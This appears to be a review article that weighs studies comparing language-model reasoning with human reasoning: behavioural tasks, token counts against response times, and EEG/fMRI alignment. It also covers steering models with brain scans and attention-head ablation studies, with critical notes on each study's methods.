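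The content of the reasoning is more informative. In the example game, GPT-OSS 20B with low effort wrote that C had been red twice and answered C. With high effort, it listed all 15 results, counted the reds for each button and answered A. Written steps help a lot with this kind of counting. However, the model still compared the share of reds for each button instead of using Bayes' rule. That method would rank a button with one red from one press above a button with nine reds from ten, although the evidence for the second is far stronger.

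Choosing which button to press next takes more than counting. A model might reason that it should try the buttons it knows least about, which is the wrong strategy in this game. This could explain the smaller gain, but the researchers did not test it. They conclude more generally that models don't reliably turn their beliefs into informative actions. They also fitted a statistical model to every player's choices. With extended reasoning, the language models tended to weigh early and late evidence more evenly and to follow it more decisively in their final answers. Their sampling choices remained well below optimal.

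The models could reread all the earlier results in their prompts. If people had to rely on memory, some of their inference loss may come from forgetting. The researchers also used only one set of odds, and people's advantage in sampling might shrink in a version where exploring is the best strategy.

### Literal and intended meaning

The button game has a correct way to weigh the evidence, but in conversation people often draw conclusions that logic doesn't support, and they are usually right to do so. "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" normally implies that you won't get the money if you don't mow the lawn. In classical logic, however, "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false, so the offer doesn't settle whether you get the money if you don't mow. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven", which linguists call a biscuit conditional, implies instead that the pizza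 is there whether or not you're hungry.

In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) used standard and biscuit conditionals to separate logical reasoning from pragmatic reasoning, or working out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. They tested 25 models in October and November 2025, along with 313 native speakers of Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish. Each language had 27 conditionals of each kind.

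In the control questions, the "if" part was true and the context made clear whether the other part was true. People and models did about equally well on these. In the critical questions, the "if" part was false. For example, Mary had said that Paul would get €50 if he mowed the lawn, the lawn has not been mowed, and the question is whether Paul got €50. The table shows how often people and two of the models gave the expected answers to critical questions.

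| | Standard (lawn): "no" | Biscuit (pizza): "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| People | Over 88% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 3% |

Twelve of the models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed classical logic. Another eight, including Llama 3.3, treated nearly every "if" as "only if", which gives the expected answer about the lawn but the wrong one about the pizza. Llama 3.3 had the highest overall accuracy of the 25, but mostly because it applied one rule that happens to be right for half of the questions. The language made little difference, and models trained for reasoning did no better than the others.

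These results show how the models answer by default, but they are weaker evidence that the models lack pragmatic ability. When the "if" part is false, the logically correct answer is "undetermined". Morosi and colleagues coded people's answers as true, false or undetermined, but the models' answers only as true or false, and a model that declined to draw a conclusion apparently counted as wrong. The models also weren't told whether to treat the question as a logic problem or as part of a conversation. A simple follow-up would give each model each instruction in turn. If GPT-5 answered like people once it was told to interpret Mary as an ordinary speaker, the original difference would lie in how it understood the task.

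People also don't always give the expected answer. They gave the biscuit reading only 57% of the time, so a model that always gave it would score 100% and still differ from people.

### Response times and the length of reasoning

In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, de Varda and colleagues compared reasoning models' token counts with human response times. According to the McGovern Institute's *The cost of thinking*, they counted tokens because a model's processing time depends more on the hardware than on the problem. The preprint covered four kinds of reasoning. The published version covers seven tasks: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, judgements of logical consistency, relations such as who is taller than whom, intuitive judgements about causes, and coloured-grid puzzles from the original ARC benchmark.

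The main model was DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. In *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, Hu and Wang (2026) report correlations averaging 0.57 within tasks and a correlation of 0.97 across tasks. Arithmetic took people and models the least effort, and the grid puzzles took the most.

The correlation of 0.57 between problems of the same kind is more informative than the correlation of 0.97 between task averages. The higher figure is based on very few tasks, and almost any system would need more steps for a grid puzzle than for a sum. A correlation of 0.57 means that the number of tokens accounts for about a third of the variation in response times within a task. Some of the remaining variation must be noise in the human data.

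People and models look similar on some tasks, including syllogisms. The dataset has 32 syllogisms, answered by 24 people. Hu and Wang tested two GPT-OSS models on six of the seven tasks, including the syllogisms, and found a significant positive correlation on all six. Together with the content effects that Lampinen and colleagues found, this suggests that people and models have trouble with many of the same arguments.

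However, a model might recognise a difficult syllogism from its form. Arguments with "some are not" are generally harder than arguments with "all", and a model could have learned to write more about them whether or not it needs the extra steps. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) therefore used a task with no such formal signs of difficulty, in which participants choose the best explanation for something. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to make something "seem like part of the act". The participant chooses between two explanations, that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or, correctly, that his phone rang during a performance.

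In the study, 120 people each answered 40 of 160 items. People took longer to answer longer items, with a correlation of 0.67 between length and response time. After controlling for length, the number of tokens a model used still correlated with human response times for all seven reasoning models, from 0.23 for Qwen3-32B to 0.55 for GPT-OSS 120B. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, had a correlation of 0.20 when told to think step by step. This was not significantly lower than DeepSeek-R1's 0.33, so the study doesn't show that reasoning training caused the correlation.

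Arthur also had three models answer each item many times, with some randomness in their word choices, and averaged the number of tokens. GPT-OSS 20B's correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55 and Qwen3-32B's from 0.23 to 0.32. The length of a single piece of reasoning is evidently a noisy measurement, so studies that run each model once will tend to underestimate the match.

People and DeepSeek-R1 also tended to make errors on the same items. People were right on 82.5% of the items that the model got right and 47.8% of those it got wrong. Arthur argues that this counts against memorisation, since a model that had memorised this public dataset should get nearly everything right. It is less clear that the overlap shows shared reasoning. Each item had only two options, so 47.8% is about what people would score by guessing. Some of the items the model got wrong may have two equally good explanations,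 or a wrong answer marked as correct. Researchers could check this by asking a separate group to judge which items have a clear answer, then measuring how much overlap remains on those items.

*AI reasoning effort predicts human decision time in content moderation* (Davidson, 2025) reports a similar result for a more practical task. The length of three frontier models' reasoning predicted how long people took to make moderation decisions.

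### Whether length measures effort

If a model needs its written steps to solve a problem, removing them should make it less accurate. Vankov and colleagues varied the length of GPT-OSS 120B's reasoning on six of the tasks and also tried removing it. Accuracy hardly changed on five of the six. The model also wrote about as much when adding single-digit numbers as when adding double-digit ones, while people took longer over the double-digit sums. They suggest that the models had learned from examples in which harder problems had longer solutions, and were reproducing that pattern.

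Hu and Wang also compared three effort settings and found that the correlation with human response times stayed almost the same. They take this as a sign that the match is a stable result of training. But the setting had little effect on how much the models wrote, and almost none on arithmetic. Hu and Wang point out that a stable correlation is uninformative if the manipulation fails, so this result provides little support for either side.

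Their arithmetic results are more useful. They compared easier and harder sums, for example with and without carrying, or with two numbers and three. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons, but these were only 16 comparisons repeated at three effort settings that barely differed. Still, the models wrote more for two-digit numbers in nearly all of these comparisons, which conflicts with the result from Vankov and colleagues. Vankov and colleagues used only 12 problems, so they could easily have missed a small difference.

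The removal test and the correlation may both be right, because a model could write more about problems that are harder for it even if it would have got the answer without writing anything. Length would then indicate how difficult a problem is, but not how much work the model needed to solve it.

Even if length did measure effort, people and models could put similar effort into a problem and solve it in different ways. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues defend the match as a robust pattern without claiming that people and models use the same algorithm.

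### Giving up and carrying on

A correlation across problems also can't show what happens once someone is stuck. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed three of the tasks from de Varda and colleagues and compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

On the grid puzzles, people's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' successful attempts were shorter than their failed ones. The intuitive judgements showed the same pattern, although the effect in people was small and not significant. The models' reasoning was about 28% shorter when they succeeded. On relational problems, successful attempts were longer in both groups when Wang analysed people and models separately, but shorter in models when he analysed them together on the problems they shared. Each model made only five to eight errors on this task,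 too few to support a firm conclusion.

Wang's explanation is that people sometimes give up early on a problem that looks hopeless, while models keep writing. The records of the grid puzzles partly support this, because people did very little work in some failed attempts but a lot in others. They made a median of 16 changes to the grid in the fastest quarter of their failed attempts, compared with 79 in the slowest quarter. The models' failed attempts on these puzzles contained more expressions such as "wait" and "actually" than their successful attempts of the same length.

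The correlations would not show this difference, because both groups spend longer on harder puzzles. The difference may be partly because a participant who gives up can go on to the next puzzle, while a model gains nothing by stopping early unless its training penalised length.

The comparison has weaknesses in both the model data and the human data. Each model tried each puzzle once, so Wang compared one model's failure with another model's success. The analysis adjusts for how much each model usually writes, but running one model many times on the same puzzle would be a much better test. The human data don't identify individual participants, so more careful people may have both taken longer and solved more puzzles, without anyone giving up.

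### Imitation or a shared process

Language models learn from text that includes people's mistakes and explanations, so a model that makes a human error may have copied it. This is most likely for errors that people often make in writing. Response times rarely appear in text, so a model can't simply have copied those. But people tend to write longer explanations of harder problems, and a model may have learned to do the same.

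Reasoning models are also trained with rewards for correct answers, whether or not the solution looks human. This makes imitation a less complete explanation, but it doesn't remove what the model had already learned from text. On the grid puzzles, reasoning models' token counts correlated with human times at 0.16 to 0.30, while DeepSeek-V3's correlated at −0.05. The difference could be an effect of reasoning training, but DeepSeek-V3 solved only 4.5% of the puzzles, so the length of its mostly wrong answers may mean very little.

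A better test is to train a model purely by imitation. Hu and Wang describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained "student" models to copy the written reasoning of "teacher" models that had learned through rewards. The students still wrote long solutions, but their average correlation with human response times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the teachers. If copying longer solutions to harder problems were enough to produce the correlation, the students' figure should have been closer to the teachers'. Student models are often smaller than their teachers, though, so the test needs students and teachers of the same size.

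Centaur, the model trained on millions of human choices, performed close to chance in the button game and no better than comparable Llama models. Learning to predict people's choices in other experiments therefore did not give it the strategy people use in this one. It also had to answer with a single token, which may have hurt its performance more than its training did.

Imitation of human text can't easily explain the differences either. The ordinary human use of "if" must be extremely common in training text, yet twelve of the models tested by Morosi and colleagues interpreted "if" as a logician would. Later training on logic and mathematics is a plausible reason.

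Some errors that people and models share come from the problem itself, rather than from imitation or a shared process. In the button game, even the optimal agent names the wrong button in about a third of games. A person and a model given the same misleading colours would often make the same mistake even if they reasoned differently. Researchers looking for shared processes should therefore exclude the games the optimal agent gets wrong and compare errors on the rest.

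New questions rule out memorised answers, but a model can still answer them by applying a pattern it learned from human text. A more informative test changes something that should affect the proposed process. Suppose people do worse on the final answer in the button game because they forget early results. Showing them a list of those results should then reduce their errors, and hiding the early results from a model should increase its errors in the same kinds of game. There would be no particular reason to expect that increase in a model that had only copied typical human answers.

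Researchers could also train two small models on text that differs only in whether it contains people's worked solutions and common mistakes, then give both the same rewards for correct answers. If both made the same human-like errors, this would show that models can make those errors without imitating such text. The experiment would be expensive with a large model, but some of the tasks, such as arithmetic with carrying, are simple enough for a small one.

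## Brain recordings of people and models doing the same reasoning task

Answers and response times don't show how people and models represent a problem. Recordings of people reading stories are of limited help because language and reasoning depend on partly separate networks in the human brain. A model could therefore match the language network closely and still reason differently from people.

In *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) cite imaging work by Monti and colleagues from 2009 and a 2011 meta-analysis by Prado and colleagues, which link deductive reasoning (working out what must follow from given premises) to frontal and parietal regions largely outside the language areas. The separation is incomplete, since the regions in the meta-analysis include part of the left inferior frontal gyrus, and Merlin and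 Toneva treated the inferior frontal gyrus as a language region. A third network, the multiple-demand network, becomes active in many kinds of difficult task, so activity during a logic problem may also reflect general effort.

To compare reasoning, researchers therefore need brain recordings of people reasoning. Three recent studies have used these, one with abstract patterns, one with logic problems and one with unfamiliar video games.

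### Completing abstract patterns

Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, recorded EEG from 25 people. In each trial, participants saw a row of eight icons with the last one missing and chose it from four options. Every row followed one of eight patterns, such as AAABAAAB or ABCDDCBA. The icons changed from trial to trial, so trials of the same kind shared only the pattern. The experiment had 400 trials over five sessions, and 20 participants completed all of them. Eight open-weight models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, received the same rows as words, for example "star star star guitar star star star" followed by a question mark.

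People were right on 82.5% of the trials, and only the three largest models came close. The researchers also calculated accuracy on each of the eight patterns for people and for each model, then correlated each model's eight scores with the human scores.

| | Accuracy | Correlation with the human profile |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 0.27 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80.5% | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 75.0% | 0.70 |
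| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | Below 40% | 0.67 |

The other four models also scored below 40%, where guessing gives 25%. ABCDEEDC was the hardest pattern for people and for models.

Llama 3.3 had nearly the same average as people but did poorly on different patterns. The DeepSeek model is Llama 3.3 with further training on written reasoning, and Pinier and colleagues suggest that this training made its errors more human-like. Eight patterns are too few to support that. With so few, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, and the difference between 0.27 and 0.70 could easily be due to chance.

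The researchers also tested three closed models from mid-2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored between 99% and 100%, so the accuracy gap on this task had already closed for the strongest systems.

Reasoning has no fixed starting point, so it is hard to know which part of an EEG recording to analyse. Pinier and colleagues used an eye tracker to find each moment when a person's eyes came to rest on an icon in the row, then averaged the 600 milliseconds of EEG after these moments. They used 17 electrodes over the front of the head. For comparison, they analysed the second before the button press and a second of rest between trials.

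They compared the EEG with the models using RSA. In each model, they chose the layer that best separated the eight patterns, which was on average about halfway through the network. They chose it without using the EEG, so the choice can't have inflated the match with the brain. Models whose best layer separated the patterns more clearly tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.71.

| EEG recording | Average correlation with the eight models | Range |
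|---|---|---|
| While looking at the icons | 0.21 | 0.17 to 0.25 |
| Before the button press | −0.05 | −0.13 to 0.02 |
| At rest | −0.09 | −0.14 to −0.05 |

None of these correlations was significant. For the recordings made while people looked at the icons, the p-values ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Pinier and colleagues point out that their test can be too strict with so few patterns, and that the correlations for the icon recordings were significantly higher than those for the other two recordings. But that comparison treats the eight models as independent observations. The researchers compared every model with the same averaged EEG data, and the models' representations were similar, so a chance feature of the EEG would have raised all eight correlations together.

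The number of different icons in each pattern might also explain the result. AAABAAAB contains two and ABCDEEDC contains five. The brain usually responds differently to an image it has just seen, and a model is likely to represent a row of two different words differently from a row of five. Either effect could change the measured similarity between patterns without any reasoning. The researchers could check whether the number of different icons predicts the EEG similarities as well as the models do.

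### Logic problems in the scanner

Xiao and colleagues analysed existing fMRI recordings of people solving 70 logic problems. Of the 17 people in the dataset, they kept the ten with complete data, usable scans and accuracy above chance. About half of the problems were syllogisms, such as "All blons are pink. All pink things are young. Ken is a blon. So Ken is pink." The rest were about order, such as who is slower than whom. The invented words and names gave participants little reason to rely on prior beliefs, which had strongly affected both people and models in the study by Lampinen and colleagues.

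The researchers compared the recordings with ten open-weight models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. People judged 86.4% of the conclusions correctly. The models' accuracy ranged from 71.4% for Llama 2 7B to 97.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. About two-thirds of the conclusions were true, so the lowest score is only slightly better than answering "true" every time.

To build the encoding models, the researchers selected the numbers inside each language model that changed most when the model had to reason instead of only reading the premises. They then fitted a ridge regression and tested it on held-out problems. They estimated the noise ceiling by predicting each person's responses from other people's.

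| Problems | Ceiling (correlation) | Average model score as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms and order problems together | 0.257 | 76% |
| Syllogisms only | 0.299 | About 27% |
| Order problems only | 0.280 | About 27% |

Xiao and colleagues describe these shares as explainable variance, but they calculate them by dividing one correlation by another. Squaring the ratios gives shares of variance of about 58% for all the problems together and 7% for each kind alone.

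The large drop shows that most of the high score comes from telling syllogisms and order problems apart. If a voxel is more active during order problems than during syllogisms, a regression can predict much of its activity just from the kind of problem. The researchers found that both the models' representations and the brain recordings partly separated the two kinds, which they give as the main reason for the high score. They may have increased this separation when they processed the scans, because they estimated the brain responses to each kind separately, using a different average response time for each.

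The score within each kind is more informative. Untrained models scored close to zero on it, so the trained models had learned something that helps predict how brain activity differs from one syllogism to another. The trained models still fell far short of the ceiling. The unexplained part could reflect how people combine the premises, how difficult they find a problem, or which button they are about to press. The study doesn't separate these possibilities.

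On syllogisms, the models predicted activity in the reasoning network significantly better than in the language network or the multiple-demand network. On order problems, they predicted the reasoning network better than the multiple-demand network, but the researchers report no significant advantage over the language network. Because these tests compare the scores of the ten models, they suggest that another model would give a similar result, but they don't show whether ten other people would. In each network, the researchers kept only the 10% of voxels that were most active during reasoning compared with reading the premises. The language voxels were therefore those most involved in the reasoning task, and a more typical sample of the language network might have given a clearer contrast.

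### Steering a model with brain recordings

If a model makes mistakes because it represents problems differently from people, making its representations more like the brain's should correct some of those mistakes. Xiao and colleagues tested this by changing the model's internal numbers while it answered.

1. For one person and one layer, they fitted a regression that predicts the person's scan, y, from the model's representation of the problem, x. The prediction is Wx + b, where W contains the weights and b is a constant.
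2. They took a problem that the model got wrong and the person got right. They compared Wx with the person's actual scan and calculated which small change to x would make the two more similar.
3. They changed x in that direction, recalculated, and repeated this for up to 200 steps, without letting x move further than a set distance from where it started.
4. After every five steps, they checked the model's answer. They stopped as soon as it was correct.
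5. They repeated this with the scans of the other people who had solved the problem, and counted the error as corrected if any one person's scan worked.

Suppose the model represents a problem as (2, 1), and the regression predicts that two voxels will respond with those values. If the person's scan was (1, 2), steering lowers the first number and raises the second. This calculation omits the constant b, which made steering work better but also means that the method does more than make the model's prediction resemble the scan.

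Steering corrected every error in the six models tested. The procedure made this easier to achieve, because the model has only two possible answers, steering stops when it reaches the right one, and each problem gets several attempts with different people's scans. Individual people's scans corrected between 52% and 86% of the errors. When the researchers applied a similar procedure to problems the models had already solved, it turned 37.6% of the correct answers into wrong ones at the widest limit on x. They had expected that this could happen, because a person who solves a problem may still represent it in a way that is closer to the wrong answer than the model's representation was.

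The researchers then averaged the changes that had corrected an error and applied the average to new problems, without new scans. This made four of the six models more accurate. The control used random directions that had not been selected for correcting errors, so the comparison can't separate the effect of using brain data from the effect of that selection.

In the last experiment, they trained all ten models on the 70 problems and their correct answers. One version of each model was also rewarded for similarity to the scans on problems that the model had got wrong. On new problems of the same two kinds, this version beat the ordinarily trained one by an average of 2.2 percentage points, with gains from 0.5 to 6.4 points in individual models. This average is a much better guide to the method's effect than the widely quoted gain of 13 points, which is from Mistral 7B on a different kind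 of problem, with premises such as "if P then Q". The 13 points are the difference between the best of five runs that used the scans (83.7%) and the best of five that didn't (70.5%).

The controls give some support to the idea that real brain signals matter:

- Random data in place of the scans corrected fewer errors during steering. In training, random data also improved on ordinary training, but by less than the real scans did. Part of the gain therefore comes from adding the extra goal, whatever data it uses.
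- Random data with the same average as the real scans had almost no effect on steering, so the average alone can't explain the result.
- Labels for the correct answers, used in place of the scans, did no better than random data.
- Scans of the reasoning network corrected more errors than scans of the other two networks.

A stronger control would pair each problem with a real scan from a different problem. Real scans differ from random data in many ways. For example, neighbouring voxels tend to be active together. Shuffled scans would keep these properties but lose the link to the problem. If they worked as well as correctly matched scans, the gain would have little to do with how people reason about a particular problem.

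The scans may also contain the answer. The researchers used only scans from people who had answered correctly, and those people pressed one button for "true" and another for "false". The voxels they analysed include part of the precentral gyrus, where the brain controls movement. The answer labels did not help, which counts against this explanation, but a label with two values is a much cruder training signal than a pattern across many voxels. Leaving out the precentral gyrus would be a simple way to check.

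Xiao and colleagues repeated the procedure with brain scans of 20 people comparing the shapes and textures of images. The five models read descriptions of the images. Steering corrected around 80% of the errors, and training with the scans again gave consistent gains, so the effect isn't limited to one dataset.

Even if real brain signals are responsible for the gain, it doesn't explain why the models made mistakes. Training with the scans did not consistently raise the models' ordinary encoding scores. The researchers reply that people make mistakes too, and that the training targeted only the problems a model had got wrong, so accuracy and overall similarity don't have to rise together. This is reasonable, but the models still became more accurate without clearly narrowing the 73% gap within each kind of problem. The training apparently didn't supply what the encoding score had shown to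 be missing.

### Learning new video games

*Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used fMRI recordings of 32 people learning to play unfamiliar games. This takes longer than the logic problems, which took most people only a few seconds, and it requires people to form a theory and revise it. Each person played six games with nine levels each, for 60 seconds per level. All the objects were coloured squares, and players had to discover the rules. In one game, they had to push boxes into deadly holes to reach a key and a door.

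The researchers compared people with four kinds of system. One is DDQN, a reinforcement-learning agent, which learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Another, EfficientZero, also learns to predict how the game will respond and uses these predictions to plan. A third, EMPA, is a Bayesian agent that keeps track of how probable different sets of rules are and plans by simulating the game under the rules it has inferred. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) introduced EMPA and reports that it learned 90 games about as efficiently as people do. EMPA's designers had specified in advance what kinds of rules were possible.

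The fourth kind consisted of eight reasoning models from the Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek families. At each step, a model received a list of the coloured objects and their positions, wrote out its reasoning and chose a move. It could reread its reasoning from earlier steps.

The table shows how close each system came to people in the number of steps taken before first winning a level. The measure is the average distance between the two distributions on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, a distance of 0.28 corresponds to a typical difference of a factor of about 1.3, and 3.07 to a factor of about 20. The last column shows how many steps each system needed to win the same level again.

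| System | Distance from people on first wins | Median steps to win again |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 32 |
| Reasoning models | 0.28 to 0.65 | 45 to 88 |
| EMPA | 0.49 | 34 |
| EfficientZero | 3.22 | 40 |
| DDQN | 3.07 | 189 |

On first wins, DeepSeek V4-Pro was the most human-like, and only one of the eight reasoning models was further from people than EMPA. On repeat wins, EMPA was the closest to people. The reasoning models often repeated their first winning route exactly, including its detours, even when they had written down a shorter one. Larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly did it, so it may be a weakness of smaller models rather than a lasting difference from people.

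The first-win results also leave out levels that a system never won. People won 75% of their levels, EMPA won 64%, and the reasoning models won between 11% and 65%. A model that fails on the hardest levels can have a human-like distribution of first wins partly because its first wins come only from easier levels.

For the brain comparison, Botos and colleagues used data from 21 of the participants. They gave the reasoning models the game as each person had experienced it, and saved each model's representation of the last token before it wrote anything. They fitted the encoding models on two-thirds of the levels and tested them on the rest, with controls for button presses, the game, the level and time.

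The reasoning models predicted brain activity best in all six groups of regions. In visual areas, the strongest ones reached correlations of about 0.07 to 0.10, while the best reinforcement-learning agent stayed below 0.015. The trained Qwen models scored more than six times as high as untrained versions with the same design. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B predicted brain activity best, although DeepSeek V4-Pro played most like people. Larger models weren't consistently better at predicting brain activity.

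The EMPA result is weak evidence about Bayesian planning because the researchers represented EMPA only by the rules it had inferred, reusing data from an earlier study. A fairer comparison would also include how EMPA explores and plans.

It is also unclear how much brain activity the reasoning models failed to explain. A correlation of 0.10 corresponds to only 1% of the variance, but the researchers could not estimate a noise ceiling, the most any model could explain given the noise in the recordings, because no two people played the same game the same way. On the first level of one game, 14 of the 21 players had made a unique sequence of moves by the fifth step. Without a noise ceiling, higher scores in visual areas may only mean that the signal was clearer there.

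### The current state or the plan

Botos and colleagues conclude that the match comes from how the reasoning models represent the current state of the game, rather than from planning or learning. Shuffling the representations within a game, a level or a single attempt lowered the brain scores considerably, so the match depends on what was happening at each moment. Giving the model more information about this type of game or removing 90% of the earlier history made little difference.

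These results are good evidence that the current state is enough to produce the match. They are weaker evidence about planning, because the researchers took the representations before the model began to reason, so a model that plans exactly as people do might have scored no higher on this test.

The models also needed their written reasoning to play well. Without it, DeepSeek V3.2 won 18% of its levels instead of 65%. Because the match with human behaviour comes from models that were reasoning and the match with brain recordings comes from models that were not, neither result can explain the other.

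The earlier abstract, *Human-like learning in reasoning models*, reports a match in brain regions that previous work had linked to theory-based reasoning. The full study found the largest advantage in visual areas, which fits better with a shared description of what is on the screen. Untrained models received the same text and did badly, so text length can't be the whole explanation. But the controls did not include simple features of the screen, such as the number of objects, which trained models may represent much more clearly.

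To test planning, researchers would have to use the model's representations from when it is reasoning. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) describes a design in which people play Atari-style games in the scanner and researchers compare the players' brain activity separately with Qwen3.5's written reasoning and with its final answer. A remaining difficulty is that the model may reason its way to a different move from the person's, and its plan would then be for a different course of play.

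### Regions, stages and kinds of problem

The three studies differ in what they can locate.

| Study | Region | Stage of processing | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinier and colleagues | None, because EEG is too imprecise | While looking at the icons, but not significant | ABCDEEDC was hardest for people and models |
| Xiao and colleagues | The reasoning network more than the language network, on syllogisms | None, with one brain response per problem | Both kinds matched poorly when analysed separately |
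| Botos and colleagues | All six groups of regions, but no reliable ranking | The current state, before the model reasons | Games with several subgoals or cooperation were harder for all systems |

The poor match within each kind of logic problem is the best candidate for a difference in reasoning between models and people, because it was measured against a noise ceiling and both did the same task. To find out what the difference consists of, a researcher could check whether a model predicts the brain worse on the problems it gets wrong. The existing data include too few errors to do this for the strongest model, Llama 3.3 70B, which got only two of 70 problems wrong. Llama 2 7B got 20 wrong, but it was barely doing the task.

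New recordings would need harder problems and more precise timing. With MEG, researchers could show the premises one at a time and compare people and models after each one, before the conclusion appears or anyone prepares to press a button. If the two matched after the first premise but not after the second, the difference would probably lie in how they combine premises. Researchers can also study the model more precisely, and a follow-up to the EEG study examines individual attention heads instead of whole layers.

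## Whether the brain-like parts of a model do the reasoning

The EEG study of abstract patterns compared people's brain recordings with whole layers of a model. A layer of a large model contains dozens of attention heads, and one head could resemble the recordings while another produces the answer. Researchers can check this by scoring each head for similarity to the recordings, then removing heads to see how much worse the model does.

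### Heads, ablation and patching

Suppose a model reads "cup cup cup key cup cup cup" and has to supply the eighth word, "key". At the last position, each head gives every word so far a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A head that gives 0.70 to "key" and 0.05 to each "cup" mostly collects information about "key". The model adds the outputs of all the heads in the layer to the list of numbers for the last position.

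In ablation, a researcher sets the head's output to zero and runs the model again. If the probability of "key" falls from 0.80 to 0.50, the model was relying on that head. A small fall is harder to interpret, because another head may supply the same information. Later layers may never have received an output of zero from a head in training, so removing almost any head can make the model's predictions somewhat worse. Researchers therefore compare the result with the effect of removing random heads.

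Activation patching uses a second prompt with a broken pattern, such as "key cup key cup cup cup cup". Suppose the model gives "key" a probability of 0.10 after this prompt. The researcher runs the prompt again, but replaces one head's output with the output that head produced on the first prompt. If the probability rises to 0.25, the head carries information that favours the right answer, and its effect is 0.15.

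Patching thousands of heads one by one is slow, so researchers often use attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together. For each number in a head's output, they multiply the change between the two prompts by the slope, which is how fast the probability of the right answer rises with that number, and then add up the products. If two numbers change by 2 and −1 and their slopes are 0.05 and 0.02, the estimated effect is (2 × 0.05) + (−1 × 0.02) = 0.08.

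### Three scores for every head

*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to 17 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using the eight patterns and the recordings from the EEG study. Each prompt contained three solved examples, and the model had to give its answer as the next word, without writing out any reasoning. Accuracy ranged from 25% to 87.5%.

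The researchers gave every head three scores:

- Brain similarity: they used RSA to check whether the head's outputs and people's EEG over the front of the head treat the same patterns as similar.
- Pattern representation: they used 1,200 rows of English words, German words or symbols, as open or multiple-choice questions, and checked whether the head's outputs were more alike for rows with the same pattern.
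- Effect on the answer: they broke the pattern in the prompt, restored the head's average output from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

For the third score, they used attribution patching in most models. In Llama-3.1-70B, they also did full patching, and the two methods' top-20 lists had 19 heads in common.

The second and third scores usually pick out different heads, though they sound similar. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, had found that the heads that represent a concept consistently are largely distinct from those that drive the answer. For a given concept, the signal that drove the answer was almost unrelated between question formats, such as open-ended and multiple-choice.

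Brain similarity had almost no relation to a head's effect on the answer. The rank correlation across heads averaged 0.017 over the 17 models, and the highest was 0.077. The correlation between brain similarity and pattern representation averaged 0.10 but varied much more, from −0.20 to 0.33. It was positive in every Llama model and negative in every instruction-tuned Qwen model.

For each score, the researchers then removed heads from highest to lowest and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing the same number of random heads.

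| Heads removed first | Largest accuracy loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effect on the answer | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Best pattern representation | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Most similar to the brain | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the 125 attention heads (out of 5,120) with the largest effect on the answer lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%. Removing the brain-similar heads did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. But for finding the heads a model needed, brain similarity was a much worse guide than effect on the answer.

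### Novelty heads, repetition heads and human gaze

Pinier and colleagues also looked at which symbols the 20 most brain-similar heads in Llama-3.1-70B gave weight to. Nine heads, which they call novelty heads, favoured the symbol that appears only once, such as B in AAABAAA. Seven others, which they call repetition heads, favoured repeated symbols. When they grouped the top 20 heads in each of the 17 models separately, they found a novelty-like group in all of them and a repetition-like group in 13.

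However, novelty heads are common throughout these models. They made up 44.4% of the most brain-similar heads on average, but 46.7% of all heads. Repetition heads were slightly more common among the brain-similar heads, at 22.6% compared with 17.5%.

Removing repetition heads lowered accuracy by up to 11.2 points more than removing random heads. Removing novelty heads usually did less damage than removing random ones. Llama-3.1-70B still had 63.5% accuracy after losing 800 novelty heads, but typically fell below 50% after losing 800 random heads. The researchers suggest that novelty heads may be a by-product of training, since every head has to distribute its weights somewhere, even if its output hardly matters.

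One control run by Pinier and colleagues complicates this account. Removing 130 repetition heads from Llama-3.1-70B lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, but removing 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers lowered it by 15 points. Either some novelty heads matter, or removing heads from those layers lowers accuracy whatever they attend to. The random heads in the main comparison did not come from matching layers, so part of the difference between the kinds of head may be due to their location. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that they need layer-matched controls.

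They also compared the heads' weights with how long people looked at each icon. Both people and models generally favour certain positions in the row, so the researchers first subtracted the average for each position. In all 17 models, the weights of the strongest novelty heads then correlated positively with looking time (mean 0.37), and those of the strongest repetition heads correlated negatively (mean −0.29). Without the subtraction, both correlations were slightly negative, so the match is in how attention changes from one pattern to another.

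In five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appears only once is also the right answer. The novelty heads' correlation with gaze averaged 0.47 on those five patterns and 0.12 on the other three. People may look at that symbol because it is unusual or because they have worked out that it is the answer. They could also solve those five patterns without understanding them, by picking the symbol that appears once. Testing people on rows in which the unusual symbol is a wrong answer would separate these possibilities.

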